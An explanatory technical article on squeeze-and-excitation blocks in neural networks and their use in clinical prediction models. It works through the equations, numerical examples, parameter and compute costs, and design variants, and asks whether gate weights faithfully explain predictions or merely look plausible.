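# Squeeze-and-excitation blocks and feature re-weighting in clinical prediction models: how they work and whether their weights explain predictions

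## What feature re-weighting is and why clinical modellers adopted it

Feature re-weighting, or feature recalibration, is a technique in which a neural network multiplies each quantity it works with by a weight that it computes separately for each input. Its best-known form is the squeeze-and-excitation block, a small sub-network that computer-vision researchers introduced in 2017 to make image classifiers more accurate. Since 2019, researchers have also built the block into clinical prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a disease, will develop one, or will die within some period. In these models the weights can apply to named measurements, such as the level of the blood protein serum albumin, and modellers have offered them to physicians as an explanation of the prediction, although the weights may improve a prediction without explaining it.

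### Layers, features and channels

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in those sums until the final output, such as a probability of death, fits the outcomes of past cases. A feature is any number, or map of numbers, that the model computes with. Some features are named inputs, but most are unnamed internal quantities that arise in training.

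Networks for images rely on convolutional layers, each of which holds a set of filters, or small grids of weights. *The role of artificial intelligence in the management of liver diseases* describes how a filter slides across the image and gives a high value where the patch beneath it matches its pattern and a low value or zero elsewhere. The values from one filter at all positions form a map, called a channel. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of LeNet, an early network for small greyscale pictures. The picture enters as one channel, the first convolutional layer turns it into 6, and the second turns those into 16. In larger networks, the lowest layers tend to detect edges, colours and textures, and higher layers combine these into features such as eyes or blades of grass and eventually into whole objects. In a network for chest X-rays, one channel might respond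 to the edges of ribs and another to hazy patches in the lung.

A patient record has a different shape. This invented one belongs to a patient on dialysis:

| Visit | Albumin (g/L) | C-reactive protein (mg/L) | Creatinine (µmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | 4 | 820 |
| March | 36 | 5 | 845 |
| May | 34 | 4 | 830 |
| July | 31 | 62 | 860 |

Each column is a feature that a physician knows by name. A model could make some prediction from the July row alone, but the history matters too. In *AdaCare*, a paper on predicting risk from such records, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2019) point out that in patients with kidney failure, a long decline in albumin signals malnutrition and worsening health, whereas a sudden rise in C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, signals an acute event such as peritonitis. A convolutional layer can detect both patterns if its filters slide down the visits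 instead of across an image. A filter with weights −1 and +1 on successive values of C-reactive protein would return 1, −1 and 58 for this patient, so its channel would detect sudden rises. Trained filters usually mix several measurements, and their channels rarely have such a clear meaning.

### Gates

Logistic regression, the traditional clinical prediction model, multiplies each measurement by a coefficient and adds up the products. Once the modeller has estimated the coefficient for albumin, it is the same for every patient. A gate also multiplies, but by a number that the network computes from the patient's own record. If xᵢ is the value of one feature and x is the whole set, the gated value is

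x̃ᵢ = gᵢ(x) · xᵢ, with gᵢ(x) between 0 and 1.

Training fixes the function g, but the gate weight gᵢ(x) varies from patient to patient. Suppose two patients have the same albumin, 1.5 standard deviations below the average, which the model represents as −1.5. For the patient with normal C-reactive protein, the network might compute an albumin gate of 0.9 and pass on −1.35. For the patient with an acute infection, it might compute 0.2 and pass on −0.30. A regression can imitate this with interaction terms, each of which multiplies two measurements and has its own coefficient, but the modeller has to choose the pairs. Ma and colleagues wanted the network to find such dependencies itself. Their examples are creatinine and urea, which should get more weight when they rise, and diastolic blood pressure, which should get more in a patient with cerebrovascular disease.

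A standard squeeze-and-excitation block computes its gates with the sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which turns each feature's score a into a number between 0 and 1 separately from the other scores. The attention weights in language models usually come from the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides each result by the total, so that the weights sum to one. For three features with scores of 2, 2 and −1, the sigmoid gives gates of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.27, and the softmax gives weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If the third score rises to 2, the first two sigmoid gates stay at 0.88, but all three softmax weights become 0.33, so the first two features each lose about a third of their softmax weight although their scores have not changed.

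In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, Hu, Shen and Sun (2017) chose the sigmoid so that the block could emphasise several channels at once. A gate of 0.88 is therefore not a share of a total, and a model can set all its gates high or all of them near zero. The sigmoid acts on each score separately, but the scores come from a network that takes every feature as input, so the gates for albumin and C-reactive protein can still rise and fall together.

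The literature uses "attention" for both softmax attention and squeeze-and-excitation. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2021) fits both into one general formula and classes squeeze-and-excitation as "channel attention". Attention weights in a clinical paper may therefore be either kind, and the reader has to check which function produced them.

### From image competitions to patient records

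Hu, Shen and Sun won the 2017 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, with a network that used these blocks. The correct category was missing from the network's top five predictions for 2.251% of the test images, compared with 2.991% for the previous year's winner. The blocks added only about 0.26% to the computation of a common 50-layer network. The researchers were aiming for accuracy, and no one had to act on an explanation of the network's predictions.

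Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, describe the opacity of deep networks as a pivotal obstacle to their use in medicine, because errors can have serious consequences and clinicians need grounds for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. They also report the conventional belief that a readable model must be less accurate. Consistent with that belief, Ma and colleagues found that RETAIN, a 2016 network that attaches attention weights to visits and measurements, did worse than a plain recurrent network (one that reads the visits in order) without such weights. They adapted the squeeze-and-excitation block, hoping to get both accuracy and readable weights. They reported that their model was more accurate than every earlier model they tried and that kidney specialists found its weights sensible.

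So clinical modellers want the weights to improve predictions and to explain them in a way physicians can check. Success at one does not establish the other. Accuracy tests compare predicted risks with patients' outcomes and do not assess the gate weights. A model with sensible weights could still predict badly, and the block could improve predictions simply by making the network more flexible, even if its gate values make no sense as reasons.

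### Measuring the prediction

Most clinical papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom the model flags) against the share of patients without the event whom it wrongly flags, at every threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024) interpret the area as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

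The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Random guessing gives an area equal to the event rate, so the baseline differs between datasets.

The difference shows when the outcome is rare. One task in *AdaCare* was to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die within 24 hours, which was true of about 4.2% of the records. In 10,000 such records, a model with a sensitivity of 80% that wrongly flags 10% of the negatives would flag 336 of the 420 positives and 958 of the 9,580 negatives. Its precision would be 336 out of 1,294, or 26%, so roughly three alarms in four would be false. If half of the records were positive, the same two rates would give a precision of 89%. AdaCare reached an AUROC of 90.04% and an AUPRC of 30.37% on this task. The AUPRC is much lower than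 the AUROC, but guessing would give an AUPRC of only about 4.2%.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue from examples of this kind that precision-recall curves suit rare outcomes better, and Ma and colleagues likewise treat the AUPRC as their main measure. That argument has since come under attack. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved a simple relation between the two measures. Let t be the model's score for a randomly drawn positive case, FPR(t) the share of negative cases that score above t, and S(t) the share of all cases that do. Then, averaging over t,

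AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of FPR(t)/S(t).

Near the top of the ranking S(t) is small, and dividing by it makes errors there count for more. Correcting the order of two neighbouring patients raises the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top. Which metric is preferable depends on how the model will be used, and the rarity of the outcome is not enough to decide it. A ward that can answer ten alarms a day needs the top of the list to be right, while a screening programme that must not miss anyone should pay attention to patients with low scores. McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour patient groups in which the event is more common.

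Van Calster and colleagues also object that the AUPRC ignores true negatives, the patients correctly predicted not to have the event, and they recommend the AUROC for measuring discrimination. A paper that reports both areas is more informative than a paper that reports only one, but an AUPRC means little unless the paper also reports the event rate.

Neither area depends on whether the predicted risks are numerically correct. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, even though women at extremely high risk would now seem safe. Such a model lacks probability calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the event. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British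 models of cardiovascular risk. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second 206.

Feature recalibration rescales quantities inside the network, and a network that does this may have well or badly calibrated risks. The name can be confusing because medical statisticians also use "recalibration" for correcting a model's predicted risks after training. Ma and colleagues reported three measures for AdaCare, all of which depend only on how the model ranks patients, so their results don't show whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the outcome.

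### Judging the explanation

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. A model might predict death almost entirely from how often staff ordered a lactate test, because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. An explanation that cites low albumin would then be plausible to most physicians but not faithful. The faithful explanation would cite the number of lactate tests, and a physician might well dismiss it as an artefact.

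A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the more dangerous kind in a clinic, because it gives the physician a reason to trust a prediction that rests on something else. It is also easy to mistake for a faithful one. Ma and colleagues asked 12 experienced practitioners from the kidney departments of five hospitals how far they agreed with AdaCare's weights, and reported close agreement with clinical experience. This is evidence that the weights are plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that it cannot be evidence that they are faithful, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

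A gate weight is part of the model's computation, unlike an explanation that a separate method produces afterwards, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against concluding from this that it must be faithful. Researchers had considered attention weights inherently interpretable for much the same reason, and later experiments cast doubt on that view. A gate does affect the output, but testing is needed to show whether the output depends heavily on a measurement with a large gate.

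There is still no settled way to test faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must use proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises against claiming faithfulness until someone has solved this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg are more permissive. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

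## How a squeeze-and-excitation block computes its weights

A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel to a single number, passes the averages through a small two-layer network that returns one gate weight per channel, and multiplies each channel by its weight. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) still starts from the 2017 equations.

### The three steps

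Suppose a convolutional layer produces C channels, each a map with H rows and W columns, and let u_c(i, j) be the value of channel c in row i and column j. The squeeze step averages each map:

z_c = (1 / (H × W)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ u_c(i, j)

The block needs this average because each value a filter computes depends on only a small patch of the input. A value from one corner of a chest X-ray may carry no information about the opposite corner, whereas z_c depends on the whole image. In a patient record, the positions are points in time. If a filter that detects rises in C-reactive protein returns 1, −1 and 58 over three intervals, its channel's average is 19.3.

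The average discards where and how a channel responded. Liu and Tung (2026) point out in *ConCA* that a single strong response on a low background can have the same average as a uniform response across the map. The rest of the block cannot distinguish between the two, and later designs have tried more detailed summaries.

The excitation step turns the list of averages, z, into a list of gate weights, s:

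s = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · z))

W₁ is a matrix with C/r rows and C columns, so it produces C/r weighted sums of the averages. The ReLU function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. W₂ has C rows and C/r columns and turns these C/r values into C scores, one per channel. The sigmoid σ then maps each score to a number between 0 and 1. The reduction ratio r, usually 16, sets the width of the middle layer.

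In the scaling step, the block multiplies every value of a channel by that channel's gate weight:

x̃_c(i, j) = s_c · u_c(i, j)

The block multiplies every position in a channel by the same number, so it changes the channel's strength but not the pattern within it. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ together with the filters. Its only aim is to reduce the error of the network's final output, and it uses no labels for which channels are important.

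### An example with four channels

Take four channels with maps of two rows and two columns, and set r = 2, so that the hidden layer has two values. Suppose that training has produced these matrices:

```
W1 =  1   0   0.5  0        W2 =   1    0
      0   1  -1    1              -1    1
                                   0.5  0
                                   0    2
```

Let the averages be z = (1, 0.5, 2, 0). The two rows of W₁ give

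1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

1 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = −1.5

ReLU changes −1.5 to 0, so the hidden values are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0. Applying W₂ then gives the scores 2, −2, 1 and 0, which the sigmoid converts into gates. The table also includes one possible set of maps whose averages match those in this example.

| Channel | Map values | Average | Score | Gate | Map values after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
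| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.12 | 0, 0.24, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0, 0, 0, 5.85 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Channel 4 is empty, yet its gate is about four times as high as that of channel 2. Its row of W₂ puts weight only on h₂, which is zero here, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. The gate has no effect, because half of nothing is nothing. Training on this input would not correct it either. If L is the network's error, a small change in a gate changes the error at the rate

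∂L/∂s_c = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂L/∂x̃_c(i, j)) · u_c(i, j)

and every term of this sum is zero when the map is empty. The gate of an empty channel is therefore a by-product of what the network learned from other inputs.

Each gate can also depend on channels other than its own. Suppose the average of channel 3 drops from 2 to 0 while the other averages stay the same. The hidden values become 1 and 0.5, and the gates become 0.73, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.73. The gate of channel 2 has tripled although channel 2 has not changed, and the gate of the empty channel 4 has risen from 0.50 to 0.73.

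The sigmoid never reaches 1, so a standard gate can only shrink a feature. Even channel 1, which has the highest gate in the table, loses 12% of its strength. The block emphasizes a channel by shrinking the others more. Channel 1's average was twice channel 2's before scaling and is almost 15 times channel 2's afterwards. The overall level of the gates matters less, because later layers can compensate by rescaling. If the block feeds straight into a convolution, halving every gate and doubling the convolution's weights leaves the result unchanged.

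Most image networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel to a standard spread and so limits the effect of shrinking. In *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, Brock, De and Smith (2021) built networks without that step and found that squeeze-and-excitation blocks weakened the signal and made training unstable. Doubling the output of each block restored stability. The multiplier then lies between 0 and 2, so the block can amplify a feature as well as shrink it.

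### Why the excitation network has this form

*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* requires the excitation step to be able to learn non-linear interactions between channels and to allow high weights for several channels at once.

The ReLU provides the required non-linearity. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and each score would be a weighted sum of the averages. A rise in channel 3 would then always push a given gate in the same direction, regardless of the other channels' values. With the ReLU, h₂ in the example is above zero, and so affects the gates, only if channels 2 and 4 together exceed channel 3. If we remove the ReLU, h₂ stays at −1.5 instead of becoming zero, and the gate of channel 2 falls from 0.12 to 0.03 and that of channel 4 from 0.50 to 0.05.

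With a sigmoid, several channels can have high weights at once because the outputs, unlike those of a softmax, do not have to sum to one. Softmax weights over 2,048 channels would average about 0.0005.

A single C × C matrix could also produce the scores, but Hu, Shen and Sun chose two narrow matrices to limit the size of the block and help it generalise to new images. As a result, all the gates depend on a few hidden values. In the example, channels 1 and 3 both take their scores from h₁ alone, so their gates always rise and fall together. With r = 16, a layer with 256 channels has only 16 hidden values to determine all 256 gates. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ECA-Net*, object that this makes the link between a channel and its weight indirect, and they propose a block without the bottleneck.

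The equation above has no constant terms, or biases. Hu, Shen and Sun dropped them in their later experiments because they found that residual networks then learned the dependencies between channels more easily. Without biases, a gate equals 0.5 when all inputs to the second layer are zero. With a bias b in that layer, it equals σ(b) instead. This is useful when a modeller adds blocks to an already trained network, because random gates around 0.5 would roughly halve the features on which the trained layers rely. Liu and Tung avoided this by starting all gates close to 1, so that the new blocks changed almost nothing at first. For instance, a bias of 4 gives a gate of about 0.98 if the second layer's weights start near zero.

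### Where the block sits in a residual unit

Modellers most often add the block to residual networks, or ResNets. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had observed that a plain network with more layers could fit even its training images worse than a shallower one. They therefore let each group of layers compute a correction F(x) to its input x, and added a shortcut that carries x past those layers unchanged:

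y = ReLU(x + F(x))

If a unit works best by passing its input x through unchanged, training only has to push F(x) towards zero. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, each F consists of three convolutions. The first reduces the number of channels, the second applies 3×3 filters, and the last increases the number of channels again.

The standard squeeze-and-excitation block acts on the output of these convolutions, before the addition:

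```
x ─┬─> 1×1 conv ─> 3×3 conv ─> 1×1 conv ─> SE block ─> (+) ─> ReLU ─> y
   │                                                    ↑
   └────────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

As an equation, for each channel c,

y_c = ReLU(x_c + s_c · F_c(x))

with gates computed from F(x). The gate thus controls how much the unit changes a channel, and the channel itself always gets through. Suppose that at some position x_c is 3 and F_c(x) is 2. A gate of 0.88 gives 4.76 and a gate of 0.12 gives 3.24, so even a gate near zero leaves most of the signal in place. The correction can also be negative, because the ReLU comes only after the addition. If F_c(x) is −2, the gate of 0.88 gives 1.24 and the gate of 0.12 gives 2.76, and the lower gate leaves the channel stronger. Anyone who wants to interpret a gate has to know where in the network it sits.

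In networks without shortcut connections, Hu, Shen and Sun place the block after the non-linear function that follows each convolution. The gate then scales the whole channel, so a gate near zero almost removes the channel.

The following pseudocode covers the block and the residual unit around it:

```
function SE(U):                      # U holds C maps
    for each channel c:
        z[c] = mean of U[c]          # squeeze
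    h = ReLU(W1 · z + b1)            # C/r hidden values
    s = sigmoid(W2 · h + b2)         # C gate weights
    for each channel c:
        V[c] = s[c] · U[c]           # scaling
    return V

function residual_unit(x):
    return ReLU(x + SE(F(x)))
```

This description follows the version in the software library PyTorch. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.ops.misc* includes the biases b1 and b2, which the equation in the original paper omits. According to PyTorch's documentation page *SqueezeExcitation*, the user enters the width of the hidden layer, not the reduction ratio r, so a modeller who copies the ratio from a publication can set the wrong width. For r = 16, the correct entry is 16 with 256 channels but 32 with 512. The function returns only the rescaled features, so a modeller who wants to show the gate weights to a physician has to add code that extracts them.

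### Parameters and computing cost

W₁ has C/r × C entries and W₂ has C × C/r, so a block without biases adds

C²/r + C²/r = 2C²/r

parameters. At r = 16 this is an eighth of what a single matrix with C rows and C columns would need. ResNet-50 has 16 residual units in four stages. From one stage to the next, the maps become smaller and the channels more numerous. With one block per unit and r = 16, the count is as follows.

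| Map size | Channels | Units | Parameters per block | Parameters per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 256 | 3 | 8,192 | 24,576 |
| 28 × 28 | 512 | 4 | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 6 | 131,072 | 786,432 |
| 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 3 | 524,288 | 1,572,864 |
| Total | | 16 | | 2,514,944 |

PyTorch lists 25,557,032 parameters for ResNet-50 without the blocks, so the blocks make the network about 10% larger. Biases in the blocks would add only 16,048 more. Liu and Tung count 28.09 million parameters for the network with blocks, which matches the total with biases.

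Because the count grows with the square of C, the three blocks of the last stage hold 63% of the added parameters. Without them the increase would be just under 4%, and Hu, Shen and Sun found that removing them reduced accuracy only slightly. A block for 64 laboratory values with r = 16 has only 512 parameters.

The blocks add little computation relative to the parameters they add. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, Hu, Shen and Sun report 3.86 billion operations for ResNet-50 and 3.87 billion with the blocks. The increase is small because the excitation network uses each weight once per image, while a convolution reuses each weight at every position of the map. In the first stage, a convolution that expands 64 channels to 256 applies 16,384 weights at 3,136 positions, which takes about 51 million multiplications. The block that follows needs 8,192 multiplications to compute its gates, plus 0.8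 million additions to average the maps and 0.8 million multiplications to scale them.

The blocks increase running time by a larger percentage than they increase the number of operations. On eight graphics processors, Hu, Shen and Sun found that the blocks lengthened one training pass over 256 images by 10%, from 190 milliseconds to 209. On an ordinary processor, the time to make a prediction for one image rose from 164 milliseconds to 167. Liu and Tung timed batches of 512 images on a single newer graphics card and measured a larger increase, from 219 milliseconds without the blocks to 256 with them.

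The two-layer network is probably not the cause. Liu and Tung also timed the block by Wang and colleagues, which replaces the two matrices with a handful of weights, and it took 256 milliseconds as well. Both blocks average every map and then multiply every value in it, which involves little arithmetic but requires the processor to move all the maps through its memory.

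## Choosing the summary, the gate and the position

Anyone designing a squeeze-and-excitation block has to choose how to summarise each channel, which function turns scores into gates, how narrow to make the hidden layer and where to put the block. Most of the direct evidence comes from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, in which Hu, Shen and Sun changed one choice at a time in ResNet-50, retrained it on ImageNet and measured the top-1 error, the share of validation images for which the network's top-ranked category was wrong. The error was 23.30% without the blocks and 22.28% with the standard ones.

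These results are old and come from models trained on 1.28 million photographs, so other choices may work better for a hospital dataset with a few thousand patients. The smallest differences also mean little, because 0.05 percentage points is only 25 of the 50,000 validation images, and the paper reports one figure per design without showing how much it varies between runs.

### The summary

Replacing each channel's average with its maximum raised the error from 22.28% to 22.57%. *CBAM* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with shorter training and found almost no difference. The error was 23.14% with the average, 23.20% with the maximum and 24.56% without a block. Passing both summaries through the same two layers and adding the resulting scores lowered the error to 22.80%.

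The two summaries give nearly the same accuracy, so a clinical modeller can choose between them by what the gates should respond to. Suppose a filter that detects rises in C-reactive protein returns 58 for one interval in a patient's record and zero for the other 29. The average is 1.9, the same as for a patient whose level rose slightly at every visit. The maximum is 58, so the gates can respond to the single acute event, but a single laboratory error would affect them just as much.

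Using both summaries also changes the size of the gates. In the previous section's four-channel example, the gates were 0.88, 0.12, 0.73 and 0.50. With the same matrices, adding the scores from the maxima changes them to 0.999, 0.001, 0.97 and 0.50. Training would produce different matrices for each design, but a gate of 0.9 may still mean different things in different designs.

Any added sub-network might improve a model simply by adding parameters. To test this, Hu, Shen and Sun built a control called NoSqueeze, which has as many parameters as the standard block but leaves out the averaging. It applies the two layers separately at every position, so each gate depends only on local information. Its error was 22.93%. Of the total gain of 1.02 points, 0.37 remained without the averages and 0.65 depended on them. The comparison is imperfect because the control's gates also vary from position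 to position, but it is a good example for clinical papers that credit a gain to re-weighting. The control also needed more computation than the standard block, at 4.27 billion operations per image compared with 3.87 billion.

A single row of laboratory values needs no squeeze step, because each feature is already one number. Ma and colleagues therefore compute AdaCare's gates for the raw measurements directly from the values at each visit.

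### The gate function

The error was 22.28% with a sigmoid, 23.00% with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and 23.47% with a ReLU, and the ReLU did worse than having no block. Hu, Shen and Sun conclude only that the excitation step needs careful construction. One likely factor is that when all the hidden values are zero, a sigmoid gate is 0.5, whereas a tanh or ReLU gate is zero, which switches off the unit's correction.

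The sigmoid is also the easiest of the three to interpret. Tanh gates lie between −1 and 1, and a negative gate reverses the sign of the feature. For example, a gate of −0.8 would turn an albumin value 1.5 standard deviations below average into one 1.2 above it. A ReLU gate has no upper limit, so a reader could not tell whether a gate of 3 was high without seeing the other gates.

### The hidden layer

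The reduction ratio r hardly affected accuracy until the hidden layer became very narrow. The error was 22.29% at r = 2, 22.25% at 4, 22.26% at 8 and 22.28% at 16, while the network shrank from 45.7 million parameters to 28.1 million. At r = 32, the error rose to 22.72%.

Those blocks had between 256 and 2,048 channels. Copying r = 16 to a small clinical model can make the gates useless as explanations. With 16 laboratory values, the hidden layer would have a single value h. Without biases, the gate of feature c would be σ(w_c · h), where w_c is a fixed weight and h is never negative. Whenever h is above zero, a larger w_c gives a higher gate, so the ranking of the features would be the same for every patient. A ratio of 2 gives eight hidden values and needs only 256 parameters.

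Wang and colleagues removed the hidden layer altogether. Their block, efficient channel attention or ECA, works as follows:

1. Average each channel, as in the standard block.
2. Slide a filter of k weights along the list of averages. The score of each channel is a weighted sum of its own average and those of its nearest neighbours in the list.
3. Apply the sigmoid and multiply each channel by its gate.

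For C channels, the filter width k is about (log₂C + 1)/2, rounded to an odd number, which gives 3 for 64 channels and 5 for 256. All channels share the same k weights, so the blocks add about 80 parameters to ResNet-50, compared with 2.5 million for standard blocks.

With the earlier averages of 1, 0.5, 2 and 0 and filter weights of −0.5, 1 and −0.5, the scores are 0.75, −1, 1.75 and −1, and the gates are 0.68, 0.27, 0.85 and 0.27. If the third average drops to zero, the gates of channels 2 and 4 rise to 0.50, but channel 1's gate stays at 0.68 because channel 3 is not its neighbour. In the standard block, the same change altered all four gates.

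Wang and colleagues arrived at this design by simplifying the excitation step in stages. Expressed as top-1 error on ImageNet, their results for ResNet-50 were:

| Excitation step | Parameters per block | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 0 | 24.80 |
| Sigmoid of the average, nothing learned | 0 | 24.00 |
| Standard two layers | 2C²/r | 23.29 |
| One weight per channel, applied to its own average | C | 22.93 |
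| One full matrix | C² | 22.58 |
| ECA with k = 3 | 3 | 22.57 |

They take these results as support for their objection to the narrow hidden layer, which Guo and colleagues repeat in their survey. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. If narrowness were the problem, a ratio of 2 should have done better than 16, and it did not. Wang and colleagues also copied the figure for the standard block from Hu, Shen and Sun but trained the alternatives themselves, with different settings. In *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation*, Roberts, Tummala and colleagues trained the standard block and ECA under the same conditions, three times each, on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The standard block classified 76.2% of images correctly and ECA 75.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. ECA therefore seems to match the standard block with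 almost no parameters, which is useful, but its advantage in speed is modest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, networks with ECA processed 785 images per second during training and 1,805 when making predictions, compared with 759 and 1,620 for networks with the standard block.

ECA is poorly suited to named measurements. In an image network, training can adapt the filters so that related channels end up next to each other. The order of laboratory values in a spreadsheet is arbitrary, so the gate for albumin would depend on whichever two columns were next to it. Using the same weights for every measurement is also a problem. Suppose the central weight is 1 and the neighbouring values are average. A patient's creatinine 1.5 standard deviations above its mean gets a gate of 0.82, and an albumin 1.5 standard deviations below its mean gets 0.18, although both are bad signs. With average neighbouring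 values, no central weight can put both gates above 0.5.

The version with one weight per channel is more promising for a clinical model. When the inputs are named values, each gate depends on a single measurement, so the modeller can plot the gate for albumin against albumin and show the same curve to every physician. However, an infection can then no longer change how much albumin counts. A full matrix keeps such interactions but needs 4,096 parameters for 64 measurements.

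### The position

Hu, Shen and Sun compared four positions for the squeeze-and-excitation block around the residual unit. In these formulas, x is the unit's input, F represents the convolutions and s represents the gates.

| Position of the block | Output of the unit | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On the correction (standard) | ReLU(x + s · F(x)) | 22.28 |
| Before the convolutions | ReLU(x + F(s · x)) | 22.23 |
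| On the shortcut | ReLU(s · x + F(x)) | 22.20 |
| After the addition | s · ReLU(x + F(x)) | 22.78 |

The first three perform almost equally well, while the last loses about half of the gain. Repeated shrinking of the signal cannot fully explain this loss, because a block on the shortcut also shrinks the signal in every unit without hurting performance.

Placing the gate after the addition is the least accurate option, but it makes the gates easiest to interpret because a gate near zero almost removes the channel. In the standard position and before the convolutions, the shortcut still carries the original value past the gate. A modeller who wants to interpret the gates may accept a small loss of accuracy to have them act on the whole feature.

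Hu, Shen and Sun also moved the block inside the unit, directly after the 3×3 convolution. There are fewer channels there, so the blocks added about 0.2 million parameters instead of 2.5 million. The top-1 error was 22.48%. Networks without residual units need a different position for the block. In DenseNet-121, which joins the outputs of successive layers instead of adding them, *A survey on attention mechanisms for medical applications* (2022) puts the block between each dense block and the transition block after it.

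The depth of the blocks also matters. Using them only in the stage with 56 × 56 maps gave an error of 23.03%, compared with 23.04% for the 28 × 28 stage and 22.68% for the 14 × 14 stage. Hu, Shen and Sun also compared the gates at each depth, averaging them over 50 images each of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. In the early stages the gates were almost the same for all four categories, so a chart of gates from the first block would look much the same whatever the image contained. The gates differed more in later stages, but in the second-to-last block most were close to one, so the block changed very little, and the last block showed a similar pattern for every category. The gates most specific to a category therefore came from blocks deep in the network but before the last two.

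### Gates for positions

A standard gate applies to a whole channel and cannot favour one part of an image. Woo and colleagues therefore added a second set of gates to their block, the convolutional block attention module or CBAM:

1. Compute channel gates from both the average and the maximum, as described above, and multiply the channels by them.
2. At each position, take the average and the maximum across all channels. This gives two maps.
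3. Apply a 7×7 filter to the two maps and a sigmoid to the result. This gives one gate per position.
4. Multiply every channel by this map.

Adding the map to the channel gates reduced the error in ResNet-50 from 22.80% to 22.66%. Computing the map before the channel gates gave an error of 22.78%, and computing the two in parallel gave 22.95%. In ResNeXt-50, a related network, CBAM and the standard block had nearly the same error, at 21.92% and 21.91%.

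The map can be overlaid on an X-ray, which physicians will find more familiar than a list of channel gates. In a patient record, where positions are visits, it would give each visit a weight. But the map is the same for all channels, so it cannot show which finding mattered at a bright spot. The actual multiplier at any point is the channel gate times the position gate. Woo and colleagues also compared heat maps from a separate explanation method and judged, from example pictures, that those of the network with CBAM covered the target objects better.

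*Concurrent Spatial and Channel 'Squeeze & Excitation' in Fully Convolutional Networks* (Roy, Navab and Wachinger, 2018) introduced a similar block for medical segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of a scan with the organ or structure it belongs to. One branch is a standard block with r = 2. The other takes a weighted sum of all channels at each position and applies a sigmoid to get a gate for that position. The block then adds the two rescaled copies of the features, so a high gate of either kind preserves a value. CBAM instead multiplies the value by both gates, so one low gate is enough to suppress it. If a channel gate is 0.1 and a position gate is 0.9, this block multiplies the value by 1.0, whereas CBAM multiplies it by 0.09.

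The first test used brain MRI scans from the Multi-Atlas Labelling Challenge (MALC), 15 for training and 15 for testing, with 27 structures to label. The second used whole-body CT scans from the Visceral dataset, with 10 organs to label. An automatic procedure had labelled the 65 training scans, with some errors, and experts had labelled the 20 test scans by hand. The measure was the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect match scores 1.

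| Dataset and network | No block | Channel gates | Position gates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALC, DenseNet | 0.842 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| MALC, SD-Net | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.860 | 0.862 |
| MALC, U-Net | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.837 | 0.843 |
| Visceral, DenseNet | 0.892 | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.918 |
| Visceral, SD-Net | 0.871 | 0.892 | 0.901 | 0.907 |
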